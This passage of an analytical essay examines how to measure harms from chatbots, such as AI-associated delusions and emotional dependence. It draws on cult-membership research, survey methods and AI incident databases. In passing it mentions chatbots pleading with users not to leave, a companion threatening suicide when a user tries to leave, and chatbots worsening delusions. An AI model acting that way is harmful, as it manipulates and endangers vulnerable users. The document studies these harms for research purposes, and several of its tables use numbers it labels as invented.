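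Researchers could do a record check for AI-associated delusions by taking patients whose clinicians had recorded a delusion involving a chatbot and including them in a general health survey some months later. The share who denied having had the delusion would show what proportion of similar cases an ordinary survey misses. Asking what had happened, as well as whether it was a delusion, could also help to distinguish shame from loss of insight. Patients who agreed that they had stopped sleeping and told everyone about a discovery they had made with a chatbot, but denied that it was a delusion, would probably lack insight. Those who denied the events themselves would more likely be hiding them or have forgotten them. The result would apply only to people ill enough to have seen a clinician.

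Event-based questions are the easiest of the three methods to adopt. A survey can ask people whether a chatbot has ever pleaded with them not to leave, or whether they have stopped taking a medicine after discussing it with one. People can answer without deciding whether the chatbot manipulated or harmed them. But a yes to the first question would show only that the chatbot pleaded, not that the pleading had any effect.

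The comparison with fraud fails for emotional dependence, which has no equivalent of the payment. A subscription or long sessions show that someone uses a companion app, but not that it has made their life worse. Nor is there an offender in the usual sense. Fraud researchers have lists of victims because investigators pursue criminals and seize their files. The mail-fraud databases that Langton and colleagues analysed recorded how often each household had paid, and every payment was a loss to a victim. A chatbot company's records, by contrast, contain every conversation, and most of those are harmless.

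Without a list of people known to be dependent on chatbots, researchers would have to decide for themselves who was dependent before they could count denials. Someone who sent money to a fake lottery and says they lost nothing is mistaken or hiding it. A heavy chatbot user who says they aren't dependent may be in denial, but they may also have a job and close friends and simply enjoy talking to the chatbot.

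## Cults: what former members can and cannot tell researchers

Researchers who study cults have a similar problem. Current members usually say they joined freely, some former members say the group manipulated them, and researchers often have no record that would show who is right. From the 1970s, clinicians and sociologists argued about which accounts to trust. Most of the groups were small religious movements that demanded a lot of their members, such as the Unification Church (the "Moonies"), Scientology and the Hare Krishna movement. Critics called them cults, while sociologists came to prefer the term "new religious movements".

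Much of the public had already made up its mind about cults. In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown, in Guyana. Two months later, a survey in Washington, DC, asked people about a list of religious groups, one of them invented. One in ten claimed to have heard of the invented group, and more than a quarter had an unfavourable view of it (Barker, 1986, *Religious Movements*). People who left a real group that year probably went home to relatives who thought they already knew what had happened to them.

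### Why clinicians believed former members

The psychologist Margaret Singer ran discussion groups for people who had left cults. In *Coming Out of the Cults* (1979), she described their depression and regret over lost years, but noted that most had no severe or lasting problems of this kind. She reported that about 75% of those attending had left through legal conservatorships, in which a court gave an adult's family temporary power to remove them from the group. Many said they had been hoping for rescue and had felt powerless to leave. If a researcher had interviewed them a month earlier, with other members nearby, they might well have said they were content.

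Michael Langone, a counselling psychologist, runs an organisation that is critical of cults. In *Cult Awareness Groups and NRM Scholars* (2005), he accepts that troubled people are the ones who seek counselling, so clinicians cannot tell from their patients how often cults do harm. But he and his colleagues had worked with thousands of former members, and he does not believe that bitterness or a wish to save face could explain everything those members reported.

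Clinicians also had reasons to doubt what current members told them. A research review that Langone quotes found that current members generally seemed well adjusted, but warned that pressure to conform might be hiding their problems. Ungerleider and Wellisch, in *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (1979), examined 50 current and former members and found no mental illness in the legal sense. All 50 had contacted them about deprogramming, in which people hired by a member's family abducted the member and held them until they renounced the group. The researchers had said they were willing to present their findings in court, and acknowledged that many members cooperated for this reason. Langone argues in *Research on Destructive Cults* that many of these members wanted to appear normal to help their groups in court.

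At least two former cult members told a psychologist that, while they were still in the cult, its leaders had instructed them to answer a sociologist's advertisement for *former* members and lie. Kent and Swanson (2017) examined two court cases in which former members opposed current ones, and found that most of the former members' information was credible and that current members often lied.

Langone also tested whether people resent any group they have left. Former members of the International Churches of Christ, former Catholics and graduates of a Christian student fellowship all rated their old group on the same scale of psychological abuse. The former Catholics were more negative than the graduates, who had left only because they finished their studies. But the former Catholics' ratings were well below the scale's threshold for abuse, and several standard deviations below those of the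 former International Churches of Christ members. Ordinary resentment therefore seems a poor explanation for the highest scores. The comparison can't rule out that people the former members met after leaving influenced their ratings, and it covers only one controversial group.

### Why sociologists were sceptical

Sociologists objected that clinicians were generalising from unusual cases. Barker observes that supporters of the brainwashing theory rarely studied current members and relied heavily on former members who had been deprogrammed. Surveys by Langone and by the sociologist David Bromley both found that about 60% of deprogrammings ended with the person leaving. The others went back, so a sample of former members would miss them unless they left later. Those who left had mostly come to accept what the deprogrammers told them, so they would likely have described the group in the same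 terms.

Families could also put pressure on former members. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, describes a meeting of FAIR, a British organisation, attended that day mainly by converts' relatives. They pressed four former members to say how the movements had brainwashed them. The four replied that the ideas and the members' enthusiasm had attracted them, and that they had later become disillusioned or wanted to move on. A woman shouted, "We don't want to hear this." The four stuck to their account, but someone who depended on such a group for support might have found it easier to agree that they had been brainwashed.

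Barker also points out that stories about cults usually lack a comparison. Newspapers may report two or three suicides in a cult, but they are unlikely to mention that someone who died by suicide was an Anglican, so readers can't tell whether the cult's rate is unusual.

Sociologists had their own biases. Bromley and two colleagues called former members' negative reports "atrocity tales". Langone, in *The Two "Camps" of Cultic Studies*, complains that sociologists had no such label for current members' happy stories, which they seemed to accept uncritically. He quotes Barker admitting that social scientists had sometimes withheld damaging information about the movements because they feared critics would use it to justify deprogramming. Academic research may therefore have under-reported harm as well.

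Part of the dispute comes from confusing whether former members are truthful with whether they are typical. A former member can give an accurate account of an experience that few other members had. The court cases that Kent and Swanson examined are a good reason not to dismiss former members as witnesses, but they can't show how many people a group harmed. Researchers would need to know about everyone who joined, including those who left quietly and never spoke to a therapist or a journalist.

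### Starting at the recruitment workshop

In the 1970s, a member of the Unification Church asked Barker to study the movement. She agreed on condition that she had independent funding and a complete list of British members from which to choose interviewees at random. She also followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend residential recruitment workshops in the London area in 1979. If the church had an irresistible technique, most of them should have joined.

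In *The Making of a Moonie*, Eileen Barker found that about 90% of people who attended Unification Church workshops did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. A review of the book in The Spectator (1984) reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. An American study of 104 potential converts had very similar results. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the church could recruit almost anyone and keep them permanently.

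This design's main strength is that it does not depend on what people say about the group. Barker could count who joined and who left even if current members were lying and former members were bitter. But membership counts do not measure harm, so they do not show that the church treated the 10% well or that it did not manipulate them. Recruiters may also have been more effective elsewhere, since Langone describes the church's programme at Booneville in California as unusually systematic and relatively successful.

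The table below applies the Spectator's percentages to 1,000 people at a workshop. The numbers for harm and for the support network are invented.

| People the researcher asks | Number | Actually harmed | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former members in a support network | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| All who joined and then left | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Members after two years | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| All who joined | 100 | 20 | 20% |
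| All who attended | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

If none of the 40 remaining members admitted to any harm, a survey of them would give a rate of 0%. A clinician working with the support network would see harm in four out of five people. Both the researcher and the clinician could report their findings honestly, but neither figure would be close to the 20% rate among people who joined.

The share of people who join also depends on where the count starts. British Religion in Numbers, a catalogue of data on religion, lists 1,621 workshop applicants among Barker's samples. Applicants had already shown some interest, so the share who joined would have been far smaller if she had started with everyone whom a church member stopped in the street. The share of attenders who join is useful for judging how persuasive the workshops were, but the share of joiners who come to harm is a better measure of the risks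 of membership.

High turnover explains another disagreement. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Unification Church members, the chair of FAIR protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, because many of those hundreds would have left. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, notes that converts were more likely to be counted than leavers, because the church wanted to look successful and its opponents wanted it to look dangerous. Some parents who underestimated turnover paid to have their adult children abducted, though the children would probably have left anyway. Many of those children went back to the movement more committed than before.

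### How people left and whom they met afterwards

Two surveys of former members show how much a sample depends on where researchers look for participants. Both used snowball sampling, in which participants and contacts pass the questionnaire on to people they know. For their 1986 survey, Conway and colleagues worked with people who had closer ties to parents' organisations. By Langone's 1992 survey, far more people were leaving cults on their own and finding cult critics themselves.

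| | Conway and colleagues | Langone |
|---|---|---|
| Former members surveyed | 426 | 308 |
| Number of groups they came from | 48 | 101 |
| Share from the five largest groups | 76% | 33% |
| Left through deprogramming | About 70% | 13% |

People who leave voluntarily tend to be much less hostile. Wright's 1984 study covered 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, Hare Krishna or the Children of God. He found them through posters and newspaper advertisements around several American universities. Asked how they now felt, 67% chose "wiser for the experience", 9% chose "duped/brainwashed" and 7% chose "angry". A *Book Review* (1991) of his later monograph says he compared 45 voluntary leavers with 45 current members, and quotes him on "the almost complete absence of brainwashing accusations".

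This evidence is weaker than it looks. Wright did not interview anyone who had left through deprogramming, so the contrast with deprogrammed members depends on other studies. His respondents also had to choose a single answer, and a few who picked "wiser" explained that they had salvaged something from an experience they considered a mistake.

How former members describe their group also seems to depend on whom they spend time with after leaving. Lewis surveyed 154 former members of controversial movements for *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience* (1986). The more contact they had had with the anti-cult movement, the more likely they were to describe their old group as a stereotypical cult. Trudy Solomon had reached the same conclusion in 1981. Both took this as a sign that critics of cults had shaped former members' views.

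The correlation has at least two other explanations. People whom a group has treated badly have more reason to seek out its critics, while those with fond memories will probably avoid them. Critics may also help people recognise something that really happened. Langone describes former members who attend a workshop 20 years after leaving and say, "Now I understand what happened to me." A sociologist might suspect that the workshop had given them a new story, while a therapist might think they had finally stopped blaming themselves. Their words fit either interpretation, so a researcher would also need to know what they said before the workshop and have independent evidence of what the group did.

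Hostility towards a group is also a poor measure of distress. *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* reports Galanter's study of 66 people who had left the church. Just over a third reported serious emotional problems after leaving, yet most of the 66 remained loyal to the church and its beliefs. Those who had gone through deprogramming were more negative about it. But in a survey that Conway and Siegelman published in 1982, deprogrammed former members reported, on average, less than half as many long-term effects as other former members. If that is right, the people who condemn a group most strongly are not necessarily the most distressed. Researchers therefore need to ask about symptoms separately from opinions of the group.

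Researchers also need to interview former members soon after they leave. Barker notes that most people's accounts of joining and leaving become more selective with time, so someone interviewed after ten years may leave out whatever no longer fits the story they now tell.

### What this means for chatbot research

Researchers studying harms from chatbots, like those studying cults, have to decide whether to start with people who have come forward or with everyone who was exposed, even though using a chatbot is unlike joining a cult in most respects. People usually find support groups such as the Human Line Project, like networks of former cult members, after something has gone wrong, and may learn there what to call it. Someone who lost interest in a chatbot after a strange few weeks has little reason to join.

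Researchers who recruit from such groups could reduce the problem by interviewing newcomers before they have talked to other members. They could then tell whether someone's account changed after joining, although a change would not prove that the group had misled them. Researchers could also record how each person stopped using the chatbot, because a user who gave it up alone may describe it quite differently from one whose family took away their phone or whose delusion ended in hospital.

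A chatbot version of Barker's study would enrol people when they first install a companion app or begin to use a chatbot heavily, then follow them for a year or two, including those who quit. Recruiting people who have been heavy users for years would miss everyone who had left early, much as interviewing established cult members does. Measuring rare harms would require a large sample. If one new heavy user in 1,000 developed an AI-associated delusion (an invented rate), a study of 10,000 people would include about ten cases on average. If it found ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about five to 18. Emotional dependence may be common enough to measure with a much smaller study.

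Such a study would be harder than Barker's in one respect. She could tell from the outside whether someone had joined or left the church, but these researchers would have to assess people repeatedly for harm, and those doing badly might stop replying. It would help to ask each participant at the start to name a relative or friend whom the researchers could contact, although some people hide their chatbot use from their family and friends.

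In some respects, chatbot users should be easier to study than cult members. They have no leader who tells them how to answer a sociologist, and usually no fellow members listening in. Some will still defend a companion they love, or play down their problems because they expect ridicule. The biggest advantage is the chat log. Clinicians and sociologists often had to rely on conflicting memories of what happened inside a group, but if a user says that a companion threatened suicide when the user tried to leave, a researcher can look up the message. The log is less help in deciding whether the user stayed because of the threat or only came to think so later.

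## Surveys and estimates for people who will not identify themselves

A survey of the general public can reach people who never join a support group or talk to a journalist. But respondents still have to describe themselves accurately to a stranger, and some won't or can't. Survey researchers have developed questions that hide each person's answer, and ways of counting people through their acquaintances or existing lists.

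### Asking young adults directly

For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026), Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25. They recruited participants in July 2025 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and did not learn their names. After removing incomplete and inattentive responses, they had 952 participants.

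A screening questionnaire asked about 21 unusual experiences and how distressing they were. Buck and Maheux classed the 267 people with a distress score of 20 or more as at elevated risk of psychosis. A clinician is more likely to find a real risk in someone with such a score, but the score doesn't mean that the person is ill.

The 846 participants who had used generative AI also rated 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with it. Depending on the statement, 13.3% to 30.7% of the elevated-risk group agreed, compared with 2.8% to 14.7% of the low-risk group. The table lists five of the statements, slightly shortened.

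| Statement | Elevated risk (241 people) | Low risk (605 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI is an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 30.7% | 14.7% |
| AI can reveal that I am a special or powerful person | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| AI treats me in a special way because of who I am | 25.7% | 7.6% |
| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| AI helps me learn how people are spying on me | 13.3% | 3.3% |

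The statements describe beliefs without calling them delusions, so someone who has lost insight can sincerely agree, but many healthy people could too. The statement about powerful people is close to a political opinion, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations does treat users differently. Nobody asked how firmly participants held these beliefs or whether they held them before using a chatbot. A person who suspects the neighbours of spying may also suspect AI, and Buck and Maheux acknowledge that their measures may overlap.

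The figures of 13.3% to 30.7% therefore don't measure the prevalence of AI-associated delusions, even among young people at risk. The distress score could also misclassify some deluded people, because someone who believes they have made a world-changing discovery may be delighted rather than distressed. In the elevated-risk group, 22.0% used AI several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk group, but a single survey can't show whether heavy use worsens symptoms or symptoms lead people to use AI more.

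### How wording changes the estimate

Two American surveys from 2026 seem to conflict on how many people use AI socially. The Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center put the figure at 27% of adult internet users. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

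Most of the difference comes from the definition. The 27% in Elon's survey had used AI for at least one of seven purposes in the past six months, and two-thirds of them had used it for entertainment. Multiplying the share who chose each purpose by 27% gives figures much closer to Pew's.

| Use | Elon, share of adult internet users | Pew, share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Any of seven purposes | 27% | Not reported |
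| Entertainment | 66% of 27% = 18% | 25% |
| Discussing feelings (Elon); emotional support or advice (Pew) | 32% of 27% = 9% | 10% |
| When lonely (Elon); companionship (Pew) | 20% of 27% = 5% | 4% |
| Romantic chat | 9% of 27% = 2% | Not asked |

The match is rough because Pew asked whether people "ever" used chatbots in these ways, with no time limit. Elon University (2026) described the 27% as people with "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI, but the screening question does not establish this.

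Surveys that word the question differently get different results. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a national survey in which 16% of American adults had used AI for social companionship, four times Pew's figure. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* reports a November 2025 survey in which 6.4% of adults said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with an AI chatbot. Elon asked respondents to rate a statement about feeling emotionally connected to an AI tool, and 36% of the social users agreed, or about 10% of adult internet users.

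One Elon survey question comes closer to measuring harm. When asked what AI had ever seemed to do, 15% of the social users (equivalent to about 4% of adult internet users) ticked that it made them feel less in touch with reality. Some may have meant that they lost track of time, and others that they had begun to doubt what was real.

### Asking about other people

People may be franker about their peers than about themselves. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 students at the University of Chicago about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but the students put the figure for their peers at about 90%. The students are one another's peers, so the two figures should be similar if everyone is honest and well informed.

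The researchers attribute most of the gap to shame. They asked another 98 undergraduates to comment on the gap, and many said that admitting to AI use made a student look lazy or unable to do the work. Imas said in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that the true figure was probably close to 90%, partly because he had seen ChatGPT open on laptops all over his classroom. He accepted that only records of actual use could establish the true figure.

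Students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI. One respondent thought that a small group of heavy users made everyone else assume that most students relied on it. The Hechinger Report points out that students often overestimate how much their peers drink, take drugs and have casual sex. The 98 undergraduates were guessing at other people's motives, so their answers can't show how much of the gap comes from shame.

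The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, the 90% is the share who believed that "the average student" used AI. If 60% of students use it, then the average student does, and all 338 could correctly have answered yes. The same wording would instead understate a rare harm. If 1% of users became dependent on a chatbot, everyone could truthfully answer that the average user had not.

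Peers are also unreliable sources on secret relationships with chatbots. Many users of companion chatbots hide them from their friends, who would then underestimate dependence. Conversely, a friend who has read about "AI psychosis" might see it in anyone who talks a lot about ChatGPT.

### Hiding an answer in a total

In a list experiment, people can admit to something without anyone knowing that they have. Researchers show one random group a few harmless statements and another group the same statements plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many are true of them. If the averages are 1.2 and 1.3, the sensitive statement is true of about 10% of people. Chupilkin (2026) tried the method on language models in *Hidden Topics* and notes that it works only if people count honestly and the extra statement does not change their answers to the others.

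Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used a list experiment to estimate how many Prolific workers had ever used AI to help with a study. They asked 504 workers directly and gave lists to another 1,996. Each person in the list group saw two lists, one of which included the sensitive statement, so each list could serve as a comparison for the other.

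| Method | Respondents | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 504 | 11.31% | 8.73% to 14.29% |
| List experiment | 1,996 | 14.24% | 9.73% to 18.70% |

The difference of about three percentage points could easily be chance. The list estimate is also less precise than the direct one, even though it came from four times as many people. Judging by the intervals, a list experiment would need about ten times as many respondents as the direct question to be equally precise.

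Sehgal and colleagues required respondents to complete a practice count correctly before they could continue. If every statement on a list is true of someone, their total reveals that the sensitive one is true of them, so the researchers used pilot surveys to choose harmless statements that would rarely all be true together. About 5% of people still reached the maximum on the lists without the sensitive statement. A statistical test found no sign that adding the sensitive statement changed people's answers to the others. The order of the lists may have affected the results, but the estimate of that effect was too imprecise to tell.

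Chat logs give a stronger reason to doubt the list estimate. In a separate sample of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories, 68.4% had used it to help with a study at least once. About 63% of the survey sample also used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users resembled the donors, more than 40% of the whole survey sample would have used AI to help with a study, three times the list estimate.

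Some workers may have lied even in the list experiment, but others may have forgotten. Help from ChatGPT appeared in only 1% of the donors' submissions, so people could easily have forgotten it. The classifier may also have counted too many people, because the donors had made about 1,750 submissions each on average and one wrong label would be enough to count someone as having had help. If forgetting is the main problem, hiding people's answers won't make them more accurate.

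List experiments sometimes reveal concealment. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, found that Vietnamese undergraduates hid their use of AI to cheat when asked directly. Igor Chirikov surveyed more than 95,000 American students using an indirect method and found that at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it. He told Kapoor, of the University of California, Berkeley, that this figure was conservative because it included only students who recognised that their use wasn't allowed.

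These studies measured AI use and cheating, not psychological harm. A list experiment on emotional dependence could include a statement such as "I have cancelled plans with friends to talk to a chatbot". This would help measure dependence that people are ashamed to admit, but not dependence they don't recognise in themselves.

### Randomised response

Chupilkin traces the list experiment back to randomised response, which Warner introduced in 1965. A respondent might privately draw one of ten cards, seven printed with "I have had this experience" and three with "I have not had this experience". The respondent then answers yes or no to the statement without showing the interviewer the card.

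Let p be the probability of drawing the sensitive statement, π the true prevalence and L the share of people who answer yes. A person who has had the experience says yes with probability p, and a person who has not says yes with probability 1 − p. Therefore:

L = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π) = (2p − 1)π + (1 − p)

Rearranging gives the prevalence:

π = (L + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

With p = 0.7 and L = 0.34, the prevalence is 0.04 / 0.4, or 10%. About one in five of the people who answered yes would have had the experience, so a yes reveals little about any one person. If p were 0.5, the answers would be completely private but couldn't be used to estimate prevalence, because the formula would divide by zero.

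This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. For n respondents, the standard error is √(L(1 − L)/n) / (2p − 1). With 1,000 respondents, it is about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if they all answered a direct question honestly.

Randomised response thus reduces bias but increases variance. Bias is error that remains however many people take part, such as the undercount when some of them lie, while variance is random error that shrinks as the sample grows. The table shows the root mean square error, which is the typical size of the two combined, when the true rate is 10%, assuming everyone follows the card's instructions.

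| Respondents | Direct question, one in five deny it | Direct question, half deny it | Randomised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 5.0 points | 3.7 points |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 5.0 points | 1.2 points |

In a survey of 1,000 people, randomised response is worth using only if many of them would lie, but with 10,000 it does better whether many or few would. It might therefore suit a large survey of emotional dependence, if dependence is reasonably common.

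Randomised response is impractical for rare harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of active ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*. For a harm that affects 0.1% of people, randomised response would need about 5 million respondents to achieve a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would still run from roughly 0% to 0.2%. A direct question would need about 4,000 respondents for the same standard error if everyone answered honestly. Even if half of those affected denied the harm, a direct question would be more accurate than randomised response in any survey of fewer than about 5 million people.

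People also have to trust the procedure. If the true rate is 0.1% and 1% of respondents say no whatever card they draw, the formula gives a prevalence of about minus 0.65%. Direct questions can overestimate rare harms, because careless yes answers can outnumber the real cases, as they can in fraud surveys. Imas told Chicago Booth Review that randomising devices work less well when people don't want to admit something to themselves.

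### Counting through acquaintances

In a network scale-up survey, respondents answer questions about everyone they know, so the estimate can include people who are too ashamed to report harm or don't recognize that they have been harmed. It is unclear whether anyone has applied this method, or capture-recapture, to chatbot harm, so the examples from here on use invented numbers.

Suppose 1,000 respondents know 300 people each and report a total of 60 acquaintances who developed a delusion while using a chatbot. That is 60 cases among 300,000 acquaintances, or 0.02%. But an acquaintance may not know about the delusion, so the estimate needs a correction:

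prevalence = reported cases / (total acquaintances × share of cases they would know about)

If 1,000 interviews about respondents' acquaintances cover 300,000 people and produce 60 reports, the uncorrected prevalence estimate is 0.02%. If acquaintances would know about only a quarter of cases, the corrected estimate is 0.08%. Chance has a smaller effect. It might move the number of reports to about 45 or 75, which would change the uncorrected estimate only to 0.015% or 0.025%. Randomised response reduces bias but increases variance. Network scale-up reduces variance because each interview covers many people, but it increases bias because the result depends on a correction that is hard to measure.

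Researchers could ask people known to have had such a delusion how many of their acquaintances knew. But those people have already come forward, so they have probably told more of their friends than others would, which would make the correction too small and the estimate too low. The correction would also differ between harms, because far more people may hear about a colleague who announced that ChatGPT was conscious than about someone's secret AI girlfriend.

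The method also assumes that affected people have as many acquaintances as everyone else, but people who depend on a chatbot may have withdrawn from their friends. If they have half as many acquaintances, respondents will report them half as often, and the true rate will be twice the estimate. Respondents can also inflate the estimate by mistaking enthusiastic users for dependent ones. If 30 of the 60 reported cases were mistakes of this kind, the estimate would be twice what it should be. Respondents also rarely know how many acquaintances they have, so researchers have to estimate that number.

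When a survey asks about "you or someone you know", the share of people who say yes depends on how many people each respondent can answer for. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a survey in which 42% of American teenagers said that they or someone they knew had an AI companion in the past year. A rate of about 10% would produce that result if each teenager could answer for five people, including themselves, but a rate of about 1% would be enough if each could answer for 50.

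### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many of them appear in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can be applied to lists of people. Suppose a support group has a list of 200 people with AI-associated delusions, a group of hospitals has a list of 100, and five people are on both. The support group's list therefore includes 5% of the hospital cases. If it also includes 5% of all cases, there are 200 / 0.05 = 4,000 cases in total.

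The calculation depends heavily on those five people. Random variation in such a small overlap gives a plausible range of about 1,700 to 12,000. Researchers may also miss matches, because support groups protect their members' identities and hospitals can't freely share patients' names. If they failed to recognise two of the five matches, the estimate would rise to about 6,700.

The lists must also be independent, which is unlikely for chatbot harms. A family that takes someone to hospital may look for a support group afterwards, and severe cases are more likely to be on both lists. If this raised the overlap from five people to 20, the estimate would fall to 1,000. If hospital patients are instead too ill or embarrassed to join a group, the overlap will be smaller and the estimate too high. Using press reports as one of the lists would not solve the problem, because support groups can put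 journalists in touch with their members.

Both lists must also contain real cases from the same population and period. A support group might include people from several countries who became ill over two years, while the hospital list covers one city for six months. Most members of the group could not have appeared on the hospital list, and the small overlap would make the estimated total too large.

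Capture-recapture can estimate how many people the lists missed by chance, but not how many could never have been on them. Suppose 4,000 people with an AI-associated delusion might tell a support group or see a doctor, and another 36,000 would never do either. The support group's list and the doctors' list would both draw only on the 4,000. Even with independent lists and perfect matching, the estimate would be about 4,000 instead of 40,000.

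## Incident databases and press reports

The largest public lists of harms from AI systems draw on news coverage. Their compilers don't have to persuade anyone to answer a survey, but they depend on someone having already gone public. For chatbot harms, that is usually a bereaved family, a lawyer, or a patient who has recovered enough to talk to a journalist.

### How an event becomes an entry

The human editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive, distinguish reports (documents such as news articles) from incidents (the events those documents describe). By 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents backed by over 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

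*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires editors to identify a specific event, an AI system, a harm or near miss, and at least one adequate source before adding an entry. Editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, but in the case of an AI-associated delusion, usually nobody knows. They don't try to settle disputes about the cause, so an entry records an allegation rather than a finding.

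Editors can use court filings and regulators' notices instead of a news story, and they accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. But each of these still requires someone to put an account on the public record. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave out a victim's name when it adds nothing, but this does little to reassure someone who is afraid to approach a journalist.

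The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a second list, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as it stood in September 2025. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, where AI led to harm, or hazards, where it plausibly could.

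The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the majority label. If two of an incident's three articles describe only a hazard, the event is classified as a hazard. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles, then checks whether the event belongs with any of the ten most similar existing entries. The OECD does not verify the news stories. It gives two figures for the monitor's output, about 10 and about 30 entries a day.

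### How a Danish study became one incident

On 23 February 2026, the monitor added an entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, based on news coverage of a study of Danish patient records. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, the study covered 54,000 patients and found that chatbots can worsen delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. The summary doesn't include the number of patients who seemed to have come to harm. A hasty reader could mistake 54,000, the number of patients studied, for that figure.

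The entry also includes the model's output justifying the label "incident", which says chatbot use had "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". Patient records alone can't establish that. Counting the whole study as one incident does fit the OECD's definition, which covers harm to "a person or groups of people", so a single incident can involve one patient or several dozen.

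Under the rules that Atherton and McGregor set out, a study that reports a pattern without identifying individual events is an "issue", not an incident. Such a study can therefore add one incident to the OECD's total but none to the AI Incident Database's.

The Danish entry is not unusual. OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025) combines several Reddit users' accounts and a Rolling Stone feature about spiritual delusions into one incident. The monitor also sometimes records one event as several. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. If a family sues a year after a death, the lawsuit may well produce a second entry for that death.

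The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when someone adds up entries as if they were cases.

| What happened | People harmed | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| One death, then a lawsuit, then a settlement | 1 | Up to 3 |
| A magazine feature on users with delusions | 12 | 1 |
| A study of patient records | 60 | 1 |
| Emotional dependence that nobody made public | 500 | 0 |
| Total | 573 | Up to 5 |

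The number of people per entry here ranges from one-third to 60, and the largest group has no entries, so no single factor can convert entries into people. The AI Incident Database avoids the repetition in the first row because its editors attach a later lawsuit to the original incident. However, they sometimes keep one entry for a whole campaign and another for an event within it.

Combining the two lists wouldn't help. The main databases define incidents and harms differently, which makes comparable research difficult, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. As of July 2025 there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

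### What 71 news articles reported

In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (JMIR Mental Health, 2026), Chung, Bernier and Hudon analysed news stories linking chatbots to psychiatric crises. They searched Google News and screened the first 100 results of each search. From 214 articles in English or French, they kept 71, which described 36 different cases. Two people coded each article.

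All the percentages below are shares of articles. The abstract calls some of them shares of "cases", but their denominator is 61 and there were only 36 cases. The denominators vary because the researchers could not code every article for every question.

| What the article reported | Articles | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| A suicide | 35 of 61 | 57.4% |
| A psychiatric hospitalisation | 12 of 61 | 19.7% |
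| A fatal outcome, in articles about minors | 19 of 21 | 90.5% |
| A fatal outcome, in articles about adults aged 18 to 64 | 17 of 35 | 48.6% |
| ChatGPT as the platform | 51 of 71 | 71.8% |
| Character.AI as the platform | 10 of 71 | 14.1% |
| Chat logs or screenshots as evidence | 34 of 61 | 55.7% |
| Family testimony as evidence | 8 of 61 | 13.1% |
| A lawsuit or complaint as evidence | 7 of 61 | 11.5% |
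| Police or medical documents as evidence | 1 of 61 | 1.6% |

Counting cases instead of articles could give a very different result. Suppose that 10 of the 36 cases were suicides with an average of 3.5 articles each, and that the other 26 cases had one article each. Suicides would then account for 35 of 61 articles (57%) but only 10 of 36 cases (28%). These case numbers are invented, but they fit the published totals.

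The gap between minors and adults has the same weakness, since a few teenagers whose deaths led to prominent lawsuits could account for most of the 19 articles about deaths. Counting cases instead of articles still wouldn't show that chatbots are deadlier for minors, because journalists may not cover teenagers who survive. All ten articles about Character.AI concerned minors, while two-thirds of those about ChatGPT concerned adults. ChatGPT's large share of the coverage is weak evidence about its safety, since it has far more users than a companion app.

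A relative or lawyer has usually chosen which parts of a chat log to release, and the log can't confirm a diagnosis. Only one article relied mainly on police or medical documents, so readers usually have to take the family's or journalist's word that someone was psychotic. Such documents may well exist, since hospitals keep notes on every patient they admit.

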